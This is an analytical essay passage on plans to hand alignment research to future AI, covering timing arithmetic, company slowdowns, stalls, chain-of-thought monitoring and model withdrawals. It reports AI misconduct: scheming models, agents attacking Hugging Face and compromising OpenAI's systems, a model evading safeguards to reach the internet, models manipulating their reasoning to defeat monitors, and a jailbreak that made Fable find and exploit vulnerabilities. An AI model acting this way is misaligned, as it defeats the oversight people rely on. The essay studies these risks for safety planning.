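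Carlsmith sees three ways to automate the research despite this danger. The models that companies want to use might not scheme, or people might learn to detect and prevent scheming. If neither happens, people could still try to get good research out of a scheming model. He calls this third option "quite scary", and it would probably require people to judge the research on its merits, without trusting the model that produced it.

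## Whether the help comes in time and is used for safety

Even sound alignment research is no use if it comes too late. The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to do the research but not yet able to cause irreversible harm. A company also has to spend that period on safety, even though it could use the same AI labour to build a stronger model.

### How long the period lasts

Carlsmith expects AI to be capable of alignment research by the time it could take control. A commenter on his essay doubted this, and thought a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's talents would probably be better at seizing power than at research. AIs doing alignment research also have to work within their developers' restrictions, while AIs that have escaped do not. Carlsmith conceded that there might be a range of ability in which AI could take over but not yet do the research, although his essay concentrates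 on other cases. If AI reaches that range first, there will be no period in which it can do the research but can't yet take over, and the plan depends on having one.

If the period does exist, AI will shorten it by speeding up the work that makes models more capable. Suppose the period would last *T* months at today's pace. If AI makes capability research *c* times as fast and alignment research *m* times as fast, the period lasts *T*/*c* months. In that time, researchers get through

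*T* × *m*/*c*

months of alignment work, measured at today's pace. The table takes *T* to be 24 months.

| Speedup of capability research | Speedup of alignment research | Length of the period | Alignment work done, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 10 times | 2.4 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 10 times | 20 times | 2.4 months | 48 months |

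Speeding up both kinds of research equally leaves the total unchanged, so the plan depends on the ratio between the two speedups. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that faster work can fully make up for having less time. Some experiments take months no matter how many agents run them, and people need time to read the results and argue about them.

Delaying capabilities progress is more useful once AI is helping with alignment research. If that research goes ten times as fast, holding capabilities still for one month allows as much work as ten months would at today's pace. This is a reason to save a slowdown for when AI is speeding up the research, provided that the company recognises when that period has begun and can still stop.

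METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An equivalent estimate for alignment would be much harder to produce, since researchers have no agreed measure of alignment progress.

### Why AI may speed up capability research more

That lack of a measure may slow progress on alignment. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

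In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, argued that this difference might be permanent. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by the revenue AI brings in, or later by the world's output of chips and electricity, but they have to rely on human judgement to assess alignment, and that judgement may be wrong. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Dai concluded that capability research might be easier to automate as a matter of logic or mathematics. If so, no amount of work on automating alignment research would remove the gap. He expected the people least worried about this to push ahead as fast as they could, and thought that only laws or social pressure could stop them.

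Carlsmith replied that he basically agreed, though he is more hopeful about alignment work that resembles ordinary science. The gap would therefore be widest for conceptual questions that no experiment can settle.

The gap could also be smaller than Dai fears, or alignment research could even benefit more than capability research. Capability research needs huge training runs, so a shortage of chips might slow it more than it slows alignment research. Companies also have some freedom to choose which abilities to develop. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has given priority to recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research. That choice doesn't show which of the two will benefit more, and OpenAI has a commercial reason to want recursive self-improvement.

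### Whether companies would spend the labour on safety

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, doubts that companies will carry out the plan. Most of their employees already work on making AI more capable, and he sees no reason why companies would divide up human-level AI labour differently. The leading company will probably have a rival only a few months behind, so it can keep saying, as it does now, that it has to advance to stay competitive, until its AI is too powerful to control.

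An AI company might answer that its priorities will change when its models become dangerous. Dickens would find this easier to believe if companies were already putting safety first. A commenter replies that companies may not need to change their priorities, because if a company always spends 5 percent of its resources on alignment, the labour this buys will grow more powerful as the problem gets harder.

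The ratio in the table shows that this reply assumes the original share was enough. If AI speeds up alignment and capabilities equally, a constant share only keeps alignment level with capabilities. Dickens thinks companies spend too little on safety today. If he is right, keeping the share constant would preserve the shortfall.

Companies gave up some speed for safety in 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. OpenAI put its largest planned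 reinforcement learning run on hold in August and moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured systems first.

These decisions count against the most pessimistic version of Dickens's prediction, in which a company always finds a reason to continue. But much of the effort went into security. Fixing 18,000 security issues makes it harder for a model to escape or be stolen, though it does little to explain how the model will behave in a new situation.

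The companies themselves say they are under pressure. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He also says he is not suggesting that researchers should collectively accelerate this work greatly. Anthropic expects that, without global coordination, companies and governments will have to make difficult safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

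Investors add to this pressure. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and its shares soon dipped below their initial price. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had argued in September that new technologies bend "toward money" unless regulation changes the incentives. Karpf accepted Dario Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race.

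### How much computing power safety gets

Outsiders could partly settle this argument if companies published how much computing power they spend on alignment research. The best-known figure comes from OpenAI, which promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by 2023. That amount would have become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI bought more. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received that much.

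Another 20 percent figure, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is about safety monitoring. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the running models it monitors. That is a substantial amount, and it is used to catch dangerous actions as they happen. The figure doesn't measure how much OpenAI devotes to learning to build models that wouldn't attempt such actions.

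The companies have published more about the total supply of AI labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day to run agents, while the heaviest users spent more than $7,000. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. None of these figures separates alignment research from other work.

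A share of computing power would also be an incomplete measure. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention now limits how much the company gets out of its agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have to spend half their working week reading to get through everything their agents produce. A company could give half its agents to alignment research and still make slow progress if it didn't assign enough people to judge the results.

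### Which values to give an AI

Plans to automate alignment usually put some questions off even further. If a company could make an AI pursue any goal, someone would still have to choose the goal. For an AI meant to act independently in the world, researchers call this goal the alignment target. Alignment target analysis is the search for flaws in proposed targets, and many safety plans leave it until obedient AI assistants can help.

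Some researchers want to start now because flaws in a proposal can go unnoticed for years. This happened with coherent extrapolated volition, a fairly prominent proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, an imaginary delegate represents each person, and the delegates negotiate. This setup gives a large advantage to anyone who wants to hurt others for its own sake, and the advantage grows with the amount of harm they want to do.

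The negotiation came from Bostrom's method for helping one person weigh several moral theories. It did no harm there, because moral theories seldom require harming other theories. But some people do want others to suffer, so the negotiation became dangerous when somebody extended it to billions of people. It took careful study of the new setting to see this.

Plans to defer the question depend on a pause, or help from AI, providing enough time later, but a pause that stops outside competitors doesn't remove pressure within the group in charge. If several governments jointly controlled the most powerful AI, one of them might want to act before an election or before the coalition broke up. They would then use the best target available, including any flaws in it that nobody had found.

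An AI assistant that helps people work out what they want needs some idea of who counts as "people" and how to settle their disagreements, and giving it that idea already decides part of what it was meant to help work out. An assistant with fewer built-in assumptions may be too weak to help much. Skill at making an AI pursue a target also doesn't imply good judgement about which target to choose, so the first team to develop that skill might choose badly.

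The case for urgency weakens if people can still correct the AI afterwards, because they could then replace a bad target. Greenblatt wants people to have this ability even when AIs do almost everything else. But the analysis can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a good target. If it exposes a catastrophic flaw in a popular proposal, people in a hurry have a specific reason not to use that proposal.

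### Too many problems for one short period

The choice of values is one of many problems that would remain after somebody solved alignment. Dickens lists others in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, including the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment, and the gradual loss of human influence. A serious mistake on even one might be catastrophic. Some plans would deal with all of them after AI greatly boosts productivity but before it controls the future. Dickens thinks this could work only if the problems are much easier than they look.

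The order in which AI gains abilities makes it harder still. Dickens expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, partly because people can't reliably grade philosophy. Experts can tell that Kant's work is better than an undergraduate's, but Dickens asks whether they could judge it against Hume's. If AI research speeds up first, the period could end before AI is any good at the questions left for it. In METR's recent tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits his prediction.

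One commenter under the essay objected that many of the listed problems were governance problems that people could solve. Another argued that a superintelligence with adequate values would probably solve the rest. Dickens replied that people use "alignment" to mean two things: an AI that works out what is ethical and does it, and an AI that does what people want. Almost all current work is on the second. He noted that factory farming continues even though moral philosophers nearly agree that it is wrong, so an AI that did what people want might continue it too.

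Dickens is also sceptical of the alternative of researching these problems now. Philosophers have made little progress on some similar questions in 300 years, and he doesn't expect the next ten years to be much better. He would prefer a pause but doubts it is achievable. His pessimism is more convincing about solving these problems than about finding mistakes in proposed solutions, since someone found the flaw in the negotiation rules without first settling what is right.

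### The precedent of carbon removal

The promise of a future solution may also weaken people's efforts today. Climate researchers have studied this effect in the case of carbon removal, which takes carbon dioxide out of the air. One method is to grow plants, burn them for energy and store the carbon underground. Many modelled routes to the world's temperature targets assume that people will do this on a vast scale later in the century, which allows higher emissions in the meantime.

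In *The trouble with negative emissions*, the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters (2016) called relying on future carbon removal an "unjust and high-stakes gamble", because if the technology falls short, the carbon will already be in the air. They wanted governments to cut emissions on the assumption that it would not work at scale, though they didn't object to developing it. By the same rule, AI companies would use AI for alignment research but develop models only as fast as their existing safety methods justify.

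*The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) traces climate targets through five phases since the 1980s, alongside promised technologies that ranged from nuclear power to carbon removal. It argues that such promises helped governments put off action, and that some remained buried in the models that informed policy. The pattern is suggestive, but history can't show how much more governments would have done without the promises.

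Experiments have tested part of the claim, with mixed results. In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave some of 984 American adults information about carbon removal. Reading about certain methods made climate change seem less threatening, which in turn lowered support for cutting emissions. Reading about reforestation didn't have this effect. *In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) found that awareness of climate engineering more broadly had little effect on people's commitment to cutting emissions.

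People therefore don't always relax when they hear of a future fix. But these experiments measured how the public responded to information, whereas McLaren and Markusson were writing about governments that wanted to avoid costly decisions. AI companies are more like those governments. They profit from continuing development, and a plan to solve alignment later gives them a respectable reason to continue. Nobody can test whether OpenAI would have done more alignment research over the past few years without such a plan.

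Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, applied the same reasoning to climate change. In 2024 he said he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain AI and have the problem anyway. He expected the world to miss its climate goals either way. If he is right, the bet gives up little, but a government that adopts this view has less reason to try to meet the goals, which makes missing them more likely.

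The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping while promising to behave very well at some indefinite later date. Even if the company is sincere, its interests may lead it to wait for conclusive proof of a crisis, which never arrives. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training without such proof. According to Lotz, OpenAI did so in September after a model got around its safeguards and reached the internet, while Anthropic says its delay followed no incident. The comparison still raises a fair question about how long a delay they would accept.

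### Slowing down to lengthen the period

Slowing capability research is the most direct answer to the timing problem, because it gives alignment research more time however much AI speeds up each kind of research. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. He would then make those standards mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies.

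Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so limited that studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have relevant behavior to study. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment.

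Amodei also thinks little time may be left. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. He worries that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added proposals for legislation and another voluntary measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

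Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects of such waits in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how AI research might speed up, and the model's median results appear below.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
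|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The gap between these two milestones is a rough stand-in for the period the plan needs. Subtracting one median from the other is crude, but it suggests that the 14-day wait would lengthen the gap by about two weeks and the longer wait by one and a half to three months. If AI made alignment research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait would add about 20 weeks of work at today's pace, and the longer wait 15 to 30 months. The results for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

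He estimates that the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Other research at the company continues during the delay. The estimates depend on a highly uncertain model, but they show that pausing one activity can postpone danger by much less than the length of the pause.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, does a simpler calculation. If six more generations of Claude lead to a model that Anthropic can't stop, a 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. He considers this hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop. His calculation leaves out how much AI could speed up research in those 84 days, but that matters only if Anthropic uses the AI for safety research. The rule restricts how Anthropic uses the new model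 but doesn't require the company to use it for safety research.

The delay needed depends mainly on how much alignment work remains. Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, even with AI helping with the research. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference. Neither can measure the remaining work, so their disagreement rests largely on judgement.

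Pachocki gives two reasons for caution about stopping capability research altogether. The first is that some of the most useful safety methods came out of general progress. For example, companies could monitor a model's written reasoning only once models reasoned in writing. The second is that stronger models are needed to defend against other AI, which he considers the best argument for training much smarter models quickly. Kahn calls that argument circular because its answer to dangerous AI is more powerful AI. The argument is more persuasive as a response to known threats such as cyberattacks than as a reason to hurry towards models that nobody knows how to align.

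### If rivals keep going

The main objection to slowing down is that somebody else will catch up. Anthropic warns that a slowdown that only helps the least cautious developers could leave everyone less safe. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

This objection applies less to short delays. A company with a lead of several months can use some of it for safety work and remain ahead. But Lifland wants a delay of years, and he thinks the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

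Amodei wants Anthropic to lead because other companies copy a leader's good safety practices, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. Häggström thinks a company should stop regardless of what its rivals do and tell the public why. That would be easier to defend if it led others to stop, but nobody can guarantee that it would.

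An agreement would avoid this dilemma, and many people in the industry want one. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics who see Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention while the company keeps racing. Even if they are right about the motive, the danger could be real, and outside enforcement would be more necessary.

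According to Anthropic, a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have solved comparable problems before, as with the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but building the trust and the means of inspection took decades. Anthropic doesn't think the world has decades this time, so work on verification would have to start well before anyone needs the pause.

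## What happens when progress stalls or a model is withdrawn

Amodei's waiting periods and Pachocki's voluntary slowdowns would hold future models back on purpose. Models can also fail to arrive for reasons that nobody chose, and a model that people already depend on can disappear. A deferral plan can lose its help in four ways:

- General progress stalls, meaning that the growth of AI abilities slows sharply or stops for a long time.
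- Progress continues, but not in the ability that the plan needs.
- A company or a government withdraws an existing model.
- The model remains available but becomes too expensive to use.

A general stall in AI progress would leave the programmers with a bigger mess in the booking code, but it would help a company that has deferred alignment. The most dangerous case for that company is if models keep improving without gaining the ability it needs.

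### If all progress stalls

If progress stalls generally, the model that was meant to clean up the booking code overnight never comes out. The programmers have the same tools as before but messier code, because the loyalty scheme and the group discount now depend on the duplicated calculation. In the earlier illustration, a 28 percent chance of this was enough to make waiting a year a bad bet. Their loss is limited, though, because today's agents can merge three price calculations if the tests are good. A company that was waiting for a model able to replace a 20-year-old scheduling system can't fall back on today's agents.

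If progress stalled, an AI company would lose the future model it was counting on to do alignment research, but the danger would stop growing too. In the earlier example, there were 24 months in which AI could do alignment research but not yet cause irreversible harm. If capability research slowed to a tenth of its present speed, this period would last 20 years, and people and present-day agents could do a great deal of work in that time. Anthropic describes a stall as one of three possible futures, and thinks it would give governments and societies the most time to adapt.

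The extra time helps only if people use it. If the stall came from a shortage of money, companies might cut safety research along with everything else. The stall could also end suddenly. Anthropic suggests that getting past it might take a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, and no one can predict when such an idea will come.

Existing models would also stay in use, with their faults and dangerous abilities. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. A stall would give maintainers a chance they haven't had so far to catch up with reports like these.

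### How likely a general stall is

Anthropic lists several reasons progress might stall. Growth that looks exponential may turn out to follow an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. The judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more data and computing power. Chip factories, power grids or the connections between chips might not expand fast enough, or a sudden shock might cut the supply of chips or electricity.

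Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure, including hard-to-measure ones such as code quality, has followed the same rising curve without slowing. This is good evidence that no stall had begun by mid-2026. It is weaker evidence about 2028, since an S-curve also looks exponential until shortly before it flattens.

The most striking recent evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A loss of *L*, measured in natural logarithms, corresponds to a perplexity of e^*L*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step.

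*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, and proposes that companies use the measure for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by about 2 percent a year and now falls by about 14 percent.

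The earlier part of the curve may be just as informative about the risk of a stall. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the move to models that reason before they answer. One major source of progress therefore barely improved for years without causing a general stall.

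The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI may just have caught up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research to a model code-named Spud around March 2026, when the curve bends. It could then make further quick gains with computing power it had not yet used for pretraining. Once this backlog ran out, loss would fall more slowly again. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation must be shown to be better.

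Some of the bend may also come from the measurement. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not allow for this.

Broader measures of ability don't show the same jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note from 5 December on why two general capability indexes have stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss has not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output, such as longer reasoning. A model that predicts text much better at each step might then be only somewhat better at finishing a task.

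Other evidence also points to acceleration, though people disagree about the cause. In its filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. It defines this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's investigation of Anthropic as evidence that the company has already crossed the threshold.

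In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration might come from the same change in training that sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier. On Epoch AI's general capability index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company has sped up once, and if the cause was the same, there is no reason to expect Anthropic's acceleration to repeat.

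These writers disagree about whether progress is speeding up or just very fast, and none of them presents evidence that it has stalled. A general stall in the next year therefore looks unlikely. A team that plans to wait a few months for a better model is probably safe from a stall, but this evidence is much less useful for judging a plan that depends on several more years of progress.

The longer plan depends on chips, electricity and money. Pachocki writes that progress comes mainly from increasing computing power, and that better algorithms also tend to come from people with access to a lot of it. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove other obstacles to research. Computing power needs continued funding, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A fall in share prices makes new data centres harder to finance, but those already built can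 keep running, so the effect on models might take a year or more to appear.

Developers could also slow down for safety reasons, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its next model. For a software team waiting for that model, the delay has the same effect as a technical stall. If voluntary slowdowns become common, as Pachocki hopes, everyone who left bad code for the next release to fix will have to wait longer.

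### If models improve at the wrong things

Models could also keep improving without gaining the ability a plan needs. The programmers might get a model that writes features twice as fast but is no better at untangling old designs. They would be worse off than in a general stall, because the mess would grow faster and be no easier to fix. Something like this already happens on SlopCodeBench, where GPT-6 Astra passes slightly more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 but its code erodes slightly more.

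This uneven stall is the worst of the four cases for alignment. Suppose that AI makes capability research ten times as fast but doesn't speed up hard-to-supervise alignment research at all, because it can't interpret experiments or choose research questions. The 24-month period before models can cause irreversible harm shrinks to 2.4 months, so researchers get through only 2.4 months of that alignment work, instead of the 24 months' worth they could have done if AI had sped up neither kind of research.

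Progress is likely to be somewhat uneven, since current training, as Pachocki noted, favours abilities that are easy to measure. Epoch AI found a possible example when it looked for acceleration on four measures of ability. The fourth improved at a steady rate throughout. It was based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions.

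That is mildly encouraging, since it suggests developers might improve a neglected ability by training for it. But they can train for WeirdML because a computer can check whether the code works, and they have no comparable way to score a judgement about whether a safety result will carry over to a stronger model.

A stall in only some abilities would also be hard to notice. Time horizons would keep growing, agents would run more experiments every month, and scores on alignment benchmarks would rise, so a company could conclude that its plan was working. To check whether it was, the company would have to measure the particular abilities it is counting on, such as designing a good test for a new fault, and decide beforehand how little improvement would make it stop training stronger models.

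### A safety tool that is wearing out

A company could be in a similar position if its models improved while its means of checking them got worse. OpenAI says its main method, monitoring a model's chain of thought, is getting worse.

Models write out their reasoning because they can do only a limited amount in a single step of computation, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* To solve a complex problem, a model writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues from there. Other models and people can read these notes too. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described this as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective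 than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

OpenAI has tried to protect the method by rewarding models for their results without judging their written reasoning, so a model has no direct incentive to leave bad intentions out of it. OpenAI also hid this reasoning from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on the notes than before. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other agents and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning separate from what it supervises. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And as pretraining improves, they can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

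In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI tested some of these causes by measuring how well models reason without written notes and how well they control what they write in them. Models with lower perplexity or certain design changes reasoned better without notes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve models' control over their notes. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but the researchers conclude that monitoring will get harder as models become more intelligent.

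The fall in loss that makes a general stall look unlikely therefore also weakens a tool people planned to use to check the results. A design change could weaken it faster. In September, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that might make its reasoning harder to monitor. Greenblatt said that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Greenblatt was one researcher reacting to a news report, but OpenAI's later finding about design changes supports the general worry.

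Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair the method, for example by adding monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. In the meantime, he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general. That would be good for alignment if companies stop when they can no longer check their models, but if they continue, they will have more capable models that they are less able to check.

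### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

A model can also become unavailable after people have started to use it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners, but three days later neither was available. The two share the same underlying model, though Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse, especially in cybersecurity.

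According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday. The directive ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

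Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable about once a minute. The model last replied shortly before 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the directive arrived. The next attempt returned an error message with advice to use Claude Opus 4.8. Users had no notice period in which to finish a job or test a replacement.

The dispute was about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. In its tests, every model it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that almost all new releases would halt if recalling models over such narrow findings became the general rule. Most of these details come from Anthropic, which wanted the model restored, and the company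 says the directive gave no specific reasons.

The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and to the large cloud platforms later. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

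Fable returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Subscribers could use Fable for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July and would then have to pay for it separately. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic later extended full access for subscribers to 12 July, and that some users found the model worse than before, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted.

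The change matters to anyone who has left bad code for a future model to fix. Anthropic said the suspected jailbreak essentially consisted of "asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any software flaws". The programmers with the booking code would ask for almost the same thing. The ability to find and repair faults in unfamiliar code is useful to both defenders and attackers, so governments and developers may be most likely to restrict the models best suited to cleaning up old software.

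In other respects the damage was probably small. Nobody had used Fable for more than three days, and Opus 4.8 was a capable substitute that people already knew. A team that had built its tests and working habits around one model for a year would have had more trouble. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that even switching to an available model might require a company to check its promises to customers, its data-handling rules and its industry's regulations. It also advised companies to look for software that might still call the suspended models indirectly, such as software that automatically adopted the newest model.

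Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI was also asked that summer to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. If a government objects to a model's capabilities rather than to its developer, a rival's equally capable model may also be unavailable.

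Such an order could disrupt an alignment plan more than a software plan. The directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and a company that uses its best model for alignment research might suddenly have to take it away from some of the people directing that research. They could continue with an older model, but it might do the work less well, and some questions concern only the newest one. Colleagues would also find it harder to reproduce evidence gathered with the lost model.

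### When a company restricts its own model

A developer may also have to withdraw a model from its own researchers, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down its training service, which affected all training that used the service. Until 6 August, most of the computing power still used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new security measures.

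On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached its "critical" level of cyber ability. From then on, researchers could run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, the measured experiments used 59.2 percent less computing power on Astra-class models and 17.2 percent more on other models. The increase offset about 85 percent of the drop. Astra-class models had therefore previously used about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 percent.

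The researchers adapted quickly, which is reassuring if a model is lost but also suggests that restricting one model may not slow a company down. OpenAI concludes that when new controls block one use of computing power, it will shift to other uses, and that discussions about pacing should consider where it goes. A company could direct it to alignment research, but OpenAI's figures don't show how much went there.

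### Suppliers and outages

Commercial disputes can cut off a model too. Cursor, the code editor in the study of 806 software projects, lets programmers use models from several companies. After Elon Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models. *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI invoked a change-of-ownership clause, said it did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, and set 12 November as the end date. Anthropic announced more computing power for Claude models within Cursor, and Cursor's co-founder said talks with OpenAI were under way.

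Cursor's users were far better off than Fable's because they had more than two months' warning and another supplier ready to step in. But they hadn't caused the problem and couldn't resolve it. A team may check that a model is good enough for its cleanup without asking who owns the tool that gives the team access to the model.

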